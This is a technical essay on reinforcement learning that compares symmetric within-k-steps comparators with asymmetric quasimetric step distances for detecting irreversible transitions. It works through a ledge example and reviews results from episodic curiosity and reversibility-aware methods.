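# Symmetric Reachability Comparators and Asymmetric Quasimetric Distances for Detecting Irreversible Transitions

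## Step distances and one-way transitions

In reinforcement learning methods, a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Many of these methods need a measure of how far apart two situations are. A natural measure is the number of actions it takes to get from one to the other. This count, or a learned estimate of it, is called a temporal distance.

In exploration, a designer uses temporal distances to reward the program for reaching situations many steps away from any it remembers. A symmetric distance, which is the same in both directions, is often good enough for this. In safety work, the designer uses temporal distances to detect steps that the program will be unable to undo. A symmetric distance can't do this, because returning can take a different number of steps from going out, and is sometimes impossible.

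### The agent and its environment

The agent is the program that chooses actions, and the environment is whatever it acts on. The state is the full condition of the environment at one moment. In a maze, the state includes the agent's position and which doors are open. Often the agent receives only an observation, such as a camera image, which may omit much of the state. For example, Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that an image of a door could come from many different places in the same world.

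A policy is the agent's rule for picking its next action, possibly with some randomness. A transition is a single step in which the agent acts in state s and the environment moves to state s'. When there are finitely many states, one can draw the environment as a graph, with a node for every state and an arrow for every move that some action makes possible. Most of what follows is about arrows from s to s' for which there is no arrow from s' back to s.

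An episode is one run from a starting state until the agent reaches a terminal state or uses up a fixed number of steps. The environment then resets. A reset may put an agent that fell down a hole back at the top, but this does not count as a way back because the agent's own actions did not cause it.

In many tasks the reward is zero on nearly every step, which leaves the agent with little to learn from. A novelty bonus is extra reward for reaching states unlike those the agent remembers. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) adds such a bonus to the task reward at each step. The method compares each observation with an episodic memory, a store of observations from the current episode that empties when the episode ends. An observation is novel if it is more than some number of steps, k, from everything in the store. Instead of counting the steps,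 the method uses a within-k-steps comparator, a classifier that estimates whether two observations are at most k steps apart.

### Counting the fewest steps

The true count has a simple definition when every action has one certain outcome. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, write it as

$$d^*(x \to y) = \min\{T \ge 0 : \text{some sequence of } T \text{ actions leads from } x \text{ to } y\},$$

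and set $d^*(x \to y) = \infty$ when no sequence of any length gets there. Steccanella, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Minimum Action Distance*, study the same quantity. For a finite environment, they note, it is the length of the shortest path in the graph of states when every arrow has length one, and standard shortest-path algorithms compute it exactly.

Is $d^*$ a distance in the mathematician's sense? A metric is a function d on pairs of points that satisfies three axioms:

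- **Identity:** d(x, y) is never negative, and it is zero exactly when x = y.
- **Symmetry:** d(x, y) = d(y, x).
- **Triangle inequality:** d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), so a detour through y never beats the distance from x to z.

A function that keeps identity and the triangle inequality but may break symmetry is a quasimetric. Here it may also take the value infinity.

The distance $d^*$ is a quasimetric. The empty sequence of actions leads from any state to itself, so $d^*(x \to x) = 0$. Only identical states are at distance zero, because an empty sequence cannot change the state. The triangle inequality also holds. A shortest sequence from x to y followed by a shortest sequence from y to z leads from x to z and has length $d^*(x \to y) + d^*(y \to z)$, so the shortest sequence from x to z can't be longer than that. If either of the two sequences does not exist, the sum is infinite and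 the inequality still holds.

The argument does not depend on reversing a path, and paths need not be reversible. Suppose an action leads from x to y and no sequence of actions leads from y to x. Then $d^*(x \to y) = 1$ and $d^*(y \to x) = \infty$. Sommer and Schilling use this example to show that symmetry can fail. Milder asymmetries are common, and *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings* (Wang and Isola, 2022) lists wind, gravity and one-way roads among the causes. The paper is part of a line of research on learned quasimetrics, which are neural networks whose outputs obey the triangle inequality but may differ by direction.

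Steccanella and colleagues also describe $d^*$ as the largest function that is zero from a state to itself, at most 1 across each possible transition, and consistent with the triangle inequality. If a path of k steps leads from x to y, any function that meets these constraints is at most k from x to y. The shortest path gives the tightest limit, and $d^*$ equals that limit. Where no path exists, the constraints set no upper limit on the value.

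When transitions are random, "the number of steps from x to y" can be defined in more than one way. Steccanella and colleagues use the fewest steps after which the agent has any chance of being at y, so their distance is a lower bound on the steps an actual attempt will take. *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning* (Durugkar, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) uses the expected number of steps under a given policy. For example, suppose an agent is trying to climb a slippery ramp. Each attempt takes one step and succeeds one time in ten, and the agent slides back to its starting point when it fails. The fewest-steps distance to the top is 1, and the expected number of steps is 10.

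The fewest-steps distance and the expected time differ most where some outcome is permanent. Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, describe an agent that can walk straight to its goal over thin ice in 10 time steps, but falls through half the time and then stays stuck. The fewest-steps distance to the goal is 10, just as if the ice were solid, but the expected time is infinite because half of all attempts never arrive. To get a usable number, they count a failed attempt as the full length of the episode, 50 steps. Crossing then takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average, so a safe detour of 20 steps is better. The fewest-steps distance is simpler, and in a world without chance it equals the expected time under the best policy. It needs care where a return is possible but very unlikely, because it then gives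 a small finite value to a step that is in practice permanent.

### The way back

For a transition from s to s', the forward distance is $d^*(s \to s')$ and the return distance is $d^*(s' \to s)$. If the transition changes the state, the forward distance is always 1, since the agent has just made the move in one step. Opening a door and walking off a cliff both have a forward distance of 1, so only the return distance distinguishes them in terms of reversibility.

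If the return distance is 1, a single move undoes the step. A larger finite distance means the step is harder to undo, and an infinite distance means the transition is irreversible. Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, gives the example of a push that may make a cup slide or tip over. The two outcomes look similar, but the agent can push back a cup that slid and cannot right one that tipped.

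A symmetric distance gets the cliff badly wrong, and the error spreads beyond the two states involved. Chowdhury and colleagues work this out for the ice. Let z be the agent's state on the ice, z' its state after falling through, and g the goal. Falling takes one step, so d(z, z') ≤ 1. If d is symmetric, d(z', z) ≤ 1 as well, and the triangle inequality gives

$$d(z', g) \le d(z', z) + d(z, g) \le 1 + d(z, g).$$

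Under a symmetric metric, a fall adds at most one step to the distance to any goal, even though the fallen agent never reaches it. More data or a larger network would not help, because the bound follows from the metric axioms alone.

Definitions of reversibility in the literature mostly depend on the return distance and differ in how long a return may take. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, call an action reversible if some sequence of actions leads back to the state in which the agent took it. They also define a version in which the return must take at most K steps. In a deterministic environment, both definitions are binary, but they can classify the same action differently. For example, an action with a return distance of 40 steps is reversible, but not within 20 steps.

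A step count also leaves out action costs. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, imagine a shopping agent for which every action costs 1 except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. Removing an item from the cart undoes adding it, at a cost of 1. To undo an order that has not shipped, the agent cancels it, searches for the item again and puts it back in the cart, for a total cost of 3. If the order has shipped, the agent must return the item instead of cancelling the order, which raises the total to 12. Both recoveries take three steps, so a step count gives them the same return distance.

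Summing the costs of actions instead of counting them fixes this, and the path-joining argument still holds as long as every cost is positive. But the totals of 3 and 12 are best cases. Adding an item can fail because it goes out of stock, and the agent must then search again. Since failures can repeat, no fixed limit on total cost covers every case. Canonaco and colleagues therefore distinguish the lowest possible recovery cost from the recovery cost that a plan can guarantee, and suggest that an agent without an acceptable guarantee ask a person before acting.

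A transition is reversible only if the agent can get back to the same state, and returning to the same position is not enough. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) describes a field where the grass turns brown wherever the agent steps off the path. The agent can quickly walk back to the path, but the grass stays brown, so the return distance is infinite if the state includes the colour of the grass and small if it includes only the agent's position. The choice of what to include in the state therefore determines much of what counts as irreversible. In the extreme case, including a clock in the state makes every transition irreversible.

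An irreversible step is not necessarily bad. Hu calls the return distance of a transition its "danger", which fits a tipped cup but not every case. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can never pull them, a box against a wall may be stuck there permanently. Sometimes that makes the level unsolvable, but some targets lie next to walls, and Ferret estimates that about half of all levels require at least one irreversible action. An agent that refused all such actions could not solve those levels. Whether a permanent change is harmful depends on the goals of the agent or the people it works for, which the return distance does not measure.

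### The ledge example

A world with four states can show all three cases. States A and B are on a high platform, and the agent can walk from either one to the other in one step. From B it can drop off a ledge to C, on the ground below. C and D are also one step apart in both directions.

Version 1 has nothing else, so an agent that drops to C can walk between C and D for the rest of the episode but can never get back to the platform. In version 2, a staircase of eight steps joins D to A, and the agent can take each step up or down. To return from C to B, the agent takes one step to D, eight up the stairs to A and one across to B, so $d^*(C \to B) = 10$, whereas $d^*(B \to C) = 1$.

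| Pair x, y | x→y, both versions | y→x, version 1 | y→x, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 2 | ∞ | 9 |
| A, D | 3 | ∞ | 8 |
| B, C | 1 | ∞ | 10 |
| B, D | 2 | ∞ | 9 |
| C, D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The x→y column is the same with and without the staircase. Even the distance from A to D doesn't change, because the route over the ledge takes three steps and the stairs take eight. A method that used only this column could not distinguish a world with a way back from a world without one.

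The moves between A and B and between C and D have a return distance of 1. The drop from B to C also has a forward distance of 1, but it is irreversible in version 1 and hard to undo in version 2. If a symmetric distance assigned the drop a distance of 1 in both directions, the triangle inequality would make the distance from C back to A at most 2, but the true distance is 9 with the stairs and infinite without them.

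A limit on the number of return steps can hide the difference between the two versions. If a definition allows nine steps to get back, the drop is irreversible in both versions, but if it allows ten, the drop is reversible in version 2 only. Whether the agent should jump is a separate question that depends on its task. If the task ends at D, the drop is the quickest way to finish in either version. If the agent has to return to A afterwards, the drop leaves it stranded in version 1.

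## How a symmetric within-k-steps comparator rewards novelty

The within-k-steps comparator comes from maze navigation, where an agent can usually walk back the way it came, so a symmetric measure of distance loses little. In *Semi-parametric Topological Memory for Navigation*, Savinov, Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2018) trained one to help an agent find its way. Their agent received a five-minute recording of a walk through an unfamiliar maze and turned it into a graph with one node per observation. Edges joined consecutive observations and any two that the comparator rated as very close, so the graph captured places where the walk had crossed its own path. The agent then planned routes over the graph, and the comparator had no part in any reward.

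Later in 2018, Savinov and colleagues used almost the same network to compute the novelty bonus in their method, episodic curiosity.

### Training the comparator

The comparator consists of two networks. An embedding network E turns an observation, here a colour image of 160 × 120 pixels, into a list of 512 numbers. A smaller network C takes two such lists and outputs a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the two observations are within k steps of each other:

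$$R(o_i, o_j) = C(E(o_i), E(o_j)).$$

Splitting the work this way saves computation because the agent stores the 512 numbers instead of the image, and each comparison runs only the small network.

The training labels need no human effort. An agent takes random actions in the environment, and the method records the observations o₁, o₂, … in order. It then draws pairs from the same episode and labels them by the time between them:

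- If |i − j| ≤ k, the pair is a positive example ("close").
- If |i − j| > γk, where γ is a number greater than 1, the pair is a negative example ("far").
- Pairs in between get no label, and the network never trains on them.

The main experiments used k = 5. With a margin of γ = 5, as in the earlier navigation system, the method labels pairs up to 5 steps apart as close and pairs more than 25 steps apart as far, and discards the pairs in between.

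The gap is there because elapsed time is an unreliable guide to distance. If the agent got from one observation to another in 4 steps, the second is within 4 steps of the first. But a random agent can turn on the spot for 10 steps and end up facing the way it started. The first and last observations are then at distance zero, but without a gap their label would be "far". Over longer intervals the agent is more likely to have moved away, so a wide gap removes many of the wrong "far" labels, though not all.

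The network therefore learns to estimate whether two observations tend to occur close together when an agent acts at random, which is not quite the same as learning the shortest-path distance $d^*$. The labels also depend only on |i − j|, so they carry no information about direction.

### From comparisons to a bonus

Let M be the episodic memory. At every step, the method does the following:

1. It computes the embedding e of the current observation.
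2. It compares e with each stored embedding, which gives the values $c_i = C(e_i, e)$.
3. It combines these values into a single similarity score, $C(M, e) = F(c_1, \dots, c_{|M|})$.
4. It adds the bonus $b = \alpha(\beta - C(M, e))$ to the task reward.
5. If b is above a threshold $b_{novelty}$, it stores e. Once the memory is full, at 200 entries in the maze experiments, the new entry replaces a random old one.

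The constant α sets the size of the bonus relative to the task reward, and β sets its sign. In the DMLab mazes described below, α was 0.030 and β was 0.5, so the bonus ranged from +0.015 for a completely new observation to −0.015 for a completely familiar one. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018) point out in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent walking in circles therefore loses reward from the second lap on. Negative bonuses are risky if the agent can end the episode, because it may learn to quit early. For episodes of variable length, Savinov and colleagues recommend β = 1, which keeps the bonus from becoming negative.

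Without a storage threshold, the method would store every observation, so the current one would always be a single step from the latest entry and nothing would ever count as new. With β = 0.5 and a threshold of 0, the method stores an observation only when its similarity score is below 0.5, so the observations in memory are some distance apart.

Savinov and colleagues found that the 90th percentile works better in practice as F than the maximum. The maximum is the natural choice because one nearby memory should be enough to make a place familiar, but one false match among 200 entries would then cancel a bonus the agent should have received. With the 90th percentile, a full memory of 200 and an idealised comparator that outputs only 0 or 1, a place becomes familiar only when about twenty entries match it. An agent that stands still in a new spot could therefore receive the bonus about twenty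 times, adding another copy of the same view to memory each time, whereas under the maximum it would receive the bonus once.

### The ledge by hand

In the ledge example, states A and B are on the platform, C and D are on the ground, and the agent can drop from B to C. (The state C is unrelated to the network C.) Let k = 1, α = 1 and β = 0.5, and let the storage threshold be 0. Suppose that the comparator is always right, that F is the maximum, and that an empty memory gives a score of 0. The agent starts at A, walks to B, drops to C, walks to D and turns back.

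| Agent at | Fewest steps from a stored state | Score | Bonus | Memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | memory is empty | 0 | +0.5 | A |
| B | 1, from A | 1 | −0.5 | A |
| C | 2, from A | 0 | +0.5 | A, C |
| D | 1, from C | 1 | −0.5 | A, C |
| C | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | A, C |

The drop earns +0.5 because C is two steps from A, the only state in memory. The table is the same whether or not there is a staircase back up. Without a staircase, no bonuses remain, and the agent loses 0.5 per step until the episode ends. With one, it can still earn +0.5 at each of the first, third and fifth of the seven positions between D and A.

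In the version without stairs, an agent that maximizes only this bonus should jump. If it stays on the platform, it gets +0.5 at the start and −0.5 at every later step. If it jumps, it gets +0.5 instead of −0.5 at one of those later steps, so its total is one point higher. Jumping is the right choice for exploration, since the ground is unexplored and the agent can't see it any other way, but the bonus includes no penalty for being unable to return.

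### Why a changed channel earns nothing

Many earlier curiosity methods reward surprise instead of distance. The main one Savinov and colleagues compare against is the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which predicts features of the next observation and gives the agent a larger reward when the prediction is worse. This works as long as the unpredictable things are also the unexplored ones.

That link breaks when an agent in a maze with a valuable goal also has a remote control that switches a TV to a random channel. The agent can never learn to predict the next channel, so every press earns a reward and the agent has no reason to leave. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Storkey and colleagues trained agents without any task reward on 54 benchmark environments and observed this behaviour when they put such a TV in a maze. Savinov and colleagues call it the "couch-potato"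 problem.

Under episodic curiosity, the new picture isn't novel, because it is one step from the old one and 1 ≤ k. Pressing again doesn't help, because any channel can follow any other, so all channels are one step apart. With β = 0.5, the agent loses a little reward with each press. Savinov and Lillicrap add that a TV with a fixed set of shows eventually runs out of new ones, because they are all in memory.

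The second reason fails if the TV shows random static, which never repeats. The first still holds, but only if the network has learned that the picture on the screen is a poor indicator of distance. It can learn this only if the random agent sees enough different pictures a step or two apart during training.

### Results in the DMLab mazes

DMLab is a first-person simulator of three-dimensional mazes. Savinov and colleagues trained on hundreds of randomly generated mazes and tested on hundreds of others. An episode lasts 1,800 steps, or two minutes, with each chosen action repeated four times. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, then moves to a random place and can find the goal again. In the "Sparse" task, the agent may start in the same room as the goal. In "Very Sparse", it always starts in a different room, and "Sparse + Doors" adds doors that make the routes longer.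 A fourth task has no reward and measures how much of the maze the agent covers.

All methods used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and differed only in the bonus. The offline version of episodic curiosity trains the comparator once, on 2.5 million random steps. The online version retrains it every 720,000 steps on the agent's experience. The grid oracle is a reference method that uses the agent's true coordinates to give a bonus for each new cell. Every method had 20 million steps in total, including the comparator's training data. Results are means over 30 random seeds.

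| Method | Sparse | Very Sparse | Sparse + Doors | Coverage without reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 27.0 | 8.6 | 1.5 | 191 |
| PPO + ICM | 23.8 | 11.2 | 2.7 | 72 |
| PPO + episodic curiosity, offline | 26.2 | 24.7 | 8.5 | 475 |
| PPO + episodic curiosity, online | 41.6 | 40.5 | 19.8 | 472 |
| PPO + grid oracle | 56.7 | 54.3 | 29.4 | 796 |

In "Very Sparse", the offline agent reached the goal about two and a half times per episode and the online agent about four times, while PPO alone averaged less than once. In the easier "Sparse" task, the offline bonus made no real difference. Without reward, the online agent explored no more area than the offline one, so something other than wider exploration must explain its lead on the goal tasks.

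ICM reached a coverage of only 72, while PPO alone reached 191 with no reward to learn from. Curiosity about surprises therefore made the agent explore less than it would have with no curiosity. DMLab gives the agent a gadget that fires at walls, and videos showed the ICM agent firing it until it ran out of ammunition. But removing the fire action only raised coverage to 87. Even without a television or the fire action, the agent tended to get stuck near walls with varied textures, where Savinov and colleagues suspect a small movement changes the view most.

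These 2018 results compare the method with baselines from that time. They are good evidence that distance in steps was a better guide than prediction error in these mazes, but they don't show how the method ranks today.

Varying k from 2 to 10 moved the "Very Sparse" reward between 20.8 and 31.1 with no clear trend. Training only C and leaving the embedding network E at its random starting values still gave a coverage of 392. Replacing C with a simple formula, a dot product of the two embeddings squashed to between 0 and 1, cut coverage to 48. Coverage therefore depends mostly on the learned comparison, and also on where its training data comes from. A comparator trained in a different maze task with doors gave a coverage of 376, but one trained in a single room with unchanging wall textures gave 43.

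Savinov and colleagues also tested the television directly, by filling a quarter of the agent's view with random images. The bonus was only partly robust to them. In "Very Sparse", the offline agent's reward fell from 24.7 to 7.4 when an extra action switched among 30 pictures, barely above the 6.3 of PPO alone. With fresh noise at every step, it fell to 13.4. The online agent did better, scoring 16.8 with the pictures and 26.0 with the noise. The grid oracle's reward also fell, from 54.3 to about 36. Its bonus depends only on coordinates, so some of the loss must come from having to steer with part of the view blocked. The offline agent lost a larger share of its reward than the oracle did, so the images probably impaired the comparator too. Still, both the offline and online agents beat ICM in every variant.

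In *Go Beyond Imagination*, Fu, Peng and Lee (2023) later wrote their own version of the method for MiniGrid, a set of two-dimensional worlds with rooms, keys and doors, but could not get it to learn well. Their agent preferred the corners of rooms, which looked less like its memories than the middle did, and sometimes it stayed there. This can happen because the bonus is positive whenever the similarity score is below β, but the method stores the observation only when the score is below $\beta - b_{novelty}/\alpha$. While the score is between these two values, the agent collects a positive bonus at every step and the memory never changes. Setting the threshold $b_{novelty}$ to 0, as in the DMLab experiments, closes this gap. Fu and colleagues searched for a good threshold and didn't find one, because scores differed from corner to corner. They were testing a rival method and had to adapt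 the original to a new setting, so I would not read this as a failed replication of the maze results.

The other objection is harder to fix by tuning. Episodic curiosity rewards an agent for walking to the end of an empty dead-end corridor because the end is many steps from anything in memory, even though the agent could have predicted from the entrance what was there. A large step distance shows that a place takes effort to reach, but not that the agent will learn anything by going there.

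### Which way the check runs

Savinov and colleagues describe the novelty check in two ways. In their introduction, they count steps from memory to the agent, so an observation o is novel if $d^*(m \to o) > k$ for every stored m. When they describe the bonus module, they count steps from the agent to memory, so o is novel if $d^*(o \to m) > k$ for every m.

If the agent can undo each move with a single action, the two checks always give the same result. It can retrace any path of T steps in T steps, so $d^*(m \to o) = d^*(o \to m)$. DMLab comes close to this, since the agent can move forward or backward, step left or right, and turn left or right. In VizDoom, another maze simulator that Savinov and colleagues used, the agent can only move forward and turn. To retrace a path, it has to turn around at the start and again at the end to recover the original view. The two counts then differ by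 at most the number of steps in two U-turns, however long the path is. That may shift the point in a corridor where the agent earns its next bonus, but it will earn one in a long corridor either way.

The two checks can disagree on the ledge. Let k = 2, and suppose that only A is in memory when the agent drops to C. If we count steps from memory to C, C is two steps from A and is not novel. If we count steps from C back to memory, C is novel, because the return to A takes nine steps with a staircase and is impossible without one. The agent then earns a bonus precisely because it can't easily return. The trained comparator does not determine which check applies, because a recording in which the agent walks from A to B and drops to C gives the pair A and C the label "close" in either order.

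## What symmetric labels erase and ordered labels restore

The trained comparator in episodic curiosity holds no information about whether the agent can go back, because its training labels don't record the order of the states. Suppose an agent in the ledge world without stairs records the states A, B, A, B, C, D, C, D. With k = 1, every pair of neighbouring entries gets the label "close", whichever state comes first.

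| States x, y | "Close" labels | x just before y | y just before x |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B, C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C, D | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The labels keep only the second of the table's three columns. The step between A and B can be reversed and the drop from B to C cannot, but the training target is 1 for both pairs. It is also 1 for (C, B), although no action leads from C to B.

Reversing the recording gives D, C, D, C, B, A, B, A, which is what an agent would record in a world where it could climb from C to B but never get back down. The reversal doesn't change any gap |i − j|, so it doesn't change the labels. If the comparator is trained on pairs in both orders, no amount of such data and no choice of network will distinguish a one-way drop from a one-way climb.

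The labels still carry weak evidence of the drop. The agent can go from B to C at most once per episode, but it can cross between A and B many times. The longer it stays on the ground after the drop, the more pairs of B and C are over γk steps apart and get the label "far". A comparator may therefore give the drop a lower score than the step between A and B. But a doorway that the agent used only once can produce the same pattern of labels, so a low score could mean either an irreversible step or a rarely used passage.

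### Symmetric labels and symmetric networks

The comparator network in episodic curiosity is not itself symmetric. It receives the two embeddings concatenated into one list of 1,024 numbers and passes them through four hidden layers of 512 units. The two halves of the list have different weights, so the comparator could output 1 for (B, C) and 0 for (C, B), even though both embeddings come from the same network E.

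A dot product of two embeddings from one network is symmetric, because $e_1 \cdot e_2 = e_2 \cdot e_1$. Exploration failed when Savinov and colleagues replaced C with this dot product. On pairs from the validation data, the full comparator was right about 93% of the time and the dot product 78%. Accuracy returned to 93% when they kept the dot product but gave the two observations separate embedding networks.

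The labels depend only on the gap, so they do not train the network to distinguish direction. Separate networks $E_1$ and $E_2$ allow the score $E_1(x) \cdot E_2(y)$ to differ from $E_1(y) \cdot E_2(x)$, but that does not show that direction matters in these mazes. Savinov and colleagues leave the explanation open, noting only that separate networks can represent more functions.

One likely reason has nothing to do with direction. Suppose n places are all far from one another and their embeddings all have length r. The squared length of the sum of the embeddings can't be negative, which gives

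$$n r^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} e_i \cdot e_j \ge 0,$$

so the average dot product between two different places is at least $-r^2/(n-1)$. The output is clearly "far" only if the dot product is clearly negative. With 100 places the average can go no lower than $-r^2/99$, and the network needs very long embeddings to keep all of them apart. Separate networks have no such limit.

Even a network that can represent direction needs suitable examples to learn it. Savinov and colleagues do not specify which observation of a training pair goes first, and a test in their released code checks only the absolute gap of the "far" pairs. If training shuffles the two observations, the network learns the same target for both orders. If the earlier observation always goes first, training in the ledge world without stairs never includes the pair (C, B), so the network's output for that pair is a guess. The novelty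 check would work in either case, because it computes $C(e_i, e)$ with the stored observation first, and the stored observation is always the earlier one. Checking the way back would require swapping the inputs, and a network trained in only one order could then output anything.

### How much a fall can add to a plan's score

A classifier that outputs "close" or "far" need not obey the triangle inequality. A symmetric distance that does obey it has another problem. As the ice example showed, a one-step fall adds at most one step to the distance to any goal g.

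Chowdhury and colleagues extend this bound from a single distance to the score of a whole plan. Their planner uses a world model, a network that predicts what the agent's actions will lead to. For each plan of H steps it imagines several futures $z_2, \dots, z_{H+1}$ and gives each one the score

$$J = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \min(d(z_{t+1}, g), 1) + d(z_{H+1}, g).$$

The sum counts the steps before the agent reaches the goal, and the last term adds the steps remaining when the plan ends. The planner averages J over the futures and picks the plan with the lowest average.

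Take two futures of the same plan that agree up to the state $z_s$. In one of them the agent then falls, and in the other it gets across. Let n = H + 1 − s be the number of steps after $z_s$, and assume that d is at most 1 across every step. The difference between the two scores has two parts:

- **The sums.** They can differ only in their last n terms. Each term is between 0 and 1, so the difference is at most n.
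- **The last terms.** Let B be the distance from the fallen agent's final state back to $z_s$. From $z_s$, the successful future leads to its own final state in n steps. By the triangle inequality, the fallen agent's distance to the goal exceeds the successful agent's by at most B + n.

The fall therefore adds at most 2n + B to the score. If d is symmetric, B is also the distance from $z_s$ to the fallen agent's final state. The agent covered that distance in n steps, so B ≤ n, and

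$$J_{\text{fall}} - J_{\text{across}} \le 3n \le 3H.$$

The limit is the same however long the episode lasts. Chowdhury and colleagues mostly plan five steps ahead, so a fall counts for at most 15 steps even if the agent stays stuck for hundreds.

Half of all crossings on the ice fail. With a symmetric distance, this risk adds at most 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 to the 10 steps of a safe crossing. The total of at most 17.5 is less than the 20 steps of the detour, so the planner crosses the ice. A directional distance can make B as large as its cap, the largest value a learned distance may take, which stands in for infinity. With a cap of 50 and a fall within the five planned steps, the fallen future scores 5 + 50 = 55. The crossing then averages (10 + 55)/2 = 32.5, so the planner takes the detour. In the experiments, the planner also reached its goals far less often with a symmetric distance.

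A better world model would not help. Sommer and Schilling prove that no symmetric norm on a world model's embeddings can represent an asymmetric step distance exactly. They also show that accurate prediction does not determine which of two goals is closer in embedding space. Stretching the space along any axis and adjusting the encoder and predictor to match changes the distances but leaves the predictions exactly as accurate.

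### Symmetric summaries that reveal the drop

The bound requires symmetry, the triangle inequality and a distance of at most 1 across every step the agent can take. A symmetric distance can violate the bound if it assigns some of these steps a distance greater than 1. If both directed distances between two states are known, one can combine them into a single symmetric number, such as their maximum or their sum.

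| Pair | The two directed distances | Maximum | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B, C with stairs | 1 and 10 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| B, C without stairs | 1 and ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 1 |
| A, D with stairs | 3 and 8 | 8 | 11 | 3 |

The maximum and the sum both reveal the drop and obey the triangle inequality. For the sum, this follows from adding the inequalities for the two directions. For the maximum, the distance between x and z in either direction is at most the sum of two directed distances through y, and each of those is at most the corresponding maximum. The sum is the length of a round trip, so it is 11 for every pair that the ledge separates.

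The minimum hides the drop completely, and it isn't a metric because it can violate the triangle inequality. If two separate platforms stand above the same pit, each is at distance 1 from the pit under the minimum, but the distance between the platforms is infinite because no path joins them.

The |i − j| labels can mark two states x and y as "close" if the agent can go from x to y or from y to x within k steps, so they can record only whether the smaller of the two distances is at most k. The comparator's fault is that it discards the longer distance, which a symmetric comparator doesn't have to do.

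For a transition the agent has just made, the forward distance is 1, so the maximum equals the return distance and no information is lost. Information is lost when the states are further apart. Without stairs, the maximum between A and D is infinite, so an agent at A that relied on it would treat D as unreachable, although D is three steps away.

### Labels that depend on order

The smallest repair is to relabel the same recordings. The ordered pair $(o_i, o_j)$ gets the label 1 if 0 < j − i ≤ k, and 0 otherwise. To check a transition from s to s', one gives the trained comparator the pair (s', s), which tests whether s tends to follow s' within k steps. The pair (s, s') tests the forward direction.

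The network must be able to represent direction. A dot product of shared embeddings gives (B, C) and (C, B) the same score, so if their labels are 1 and 0, it can do no better than predict 0.5 for both.

The zeros must include pairs in reverse order, or the comparator would never see (C, B) at all. This has a side effect, because each walk from A to B then gives the pair (B, A) a label of 0, although B to A is an ordinary step. Let n(x, y) be the number of times y follows x within k steps. If training uses only pairs at most k steps apart and presents each of them in both orders, the best possible output is

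$$R(x, y) = \frac{n(x, y)}{n(x, y) + n(y, x)}.$$

On the recording above with k = 1, the return steps from B to A and from D to C each score 1/3, and the return from C to B scores 0. If the agent walked back and forth for longer, the scores of 1/3 would approach 1/2. The threshold for detecting a drop therefore has to lie between 0 and 1/2, and an ordinary two-way step will usually score at most 0.5. Adding more distant pairs labelled 0 lowers the scores of the two-way steps, while the drop stays at 0.

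### Which state came first?

*There Is No Turning Back* reaches almost the same classifier by a different route. *There Is No Turning Back* trains a network to put two observations in chronological order. The method draws two observations that are at most w steps apart, shuffles them, and trains the network to recover which came first. For a policy π, the network estimates the precedence

$$\psi_\pi(s, s') = \Pr(s' \text{ comes after } s \mid \text{both occur in the recording}).$$

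With w = k, this is the R(x, y) of the ordered comparator. The paper then defines the empirical reversibility of action a in state s as the precedence of the way back, averaged over the states s' to which the action may lead:

$$\bar\varphi_\pi(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}[\psi_\pi(s', s)].$$

If no sequence of actions leads from s' to s, s never comes after s', so the precedence is 0. In a deterministic environment, an exact estimator would therefore detect every irreversible action. It can still flag reversible actions, because a low value may only mean that the agent rarely goes back.

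The paper proves two limits on such errors. Let $\varphi_\pi(s, a)$ be the probability that an agent following π ever gets back to s. Then

$$\bar\varphi_\pi(s, a) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\varphi_\pi(s, a),$$

so if the score is 0.05, the agent returns at most 10% of the time. This concerns what the agent does under its current policy, and a safety check needs to know what it could do. For that, the paper assumes that the policy takes every action in every state with probability greater than some ρ. Any action that the agent can undo in K steps then has a score of at least $\rho^K/2$, and a lower score proves that there is no way back of that length.

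The proof has little practical use unless K is very small. Suppose an agent picks one of four actions at random a tenth of the time, so ρ = 0.025. For K = 1, the score must fall below 0.0125. For a return of ten steps, like the one up the stairs, it must fall below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, and no realistic amount of data could establish that.

In practice the method uses a threshold that the designer chooses. It can subtract a penalty from the reward after a transition that looks irreversible, or it can reject such actions before the agent takes them and draw again from the policy. The experiments cover both uses:

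- **Cartpole.** The agent moves a cart to balance a pole. With no reward except the penalty, it learned to balance for the full 200 steps. In a version with episodes of up to 50,000 steps, a random policy balanced almost indefinitely once the filter rejected its worst actions, although the filter's training data came from random episodes of about 20 steps. Two standard learning algorithms reached at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps.
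- **Turf.** This is the field where grass turns brown under the agent. A filter trained on random walks, with a threshold of 0.2, kept the agent off the grass during the whole of its training. The agent took longer to learn the task.
- **Sokoban.** An agent with the penalty learned to solve all of a set of 1,000 levels and did visibly better than the same agent without it. The estimates matched the true reversibility closely, even though some pushes take at least 17 moves to undo.

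The Cartpole result is the easiest of these to overinterpret. The episode ends when the pole falls, so an agent that avoids irreversible transitions is already doing the task. Sokoban is stronger evidence because the agent has to distinguish harmful pushes from the irreversible ones that the solution requires. A penalty suits Sokoban better than a ban because the agent can still make an irreversible push when the reward outweighs the penalty.

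### Counting actual returns

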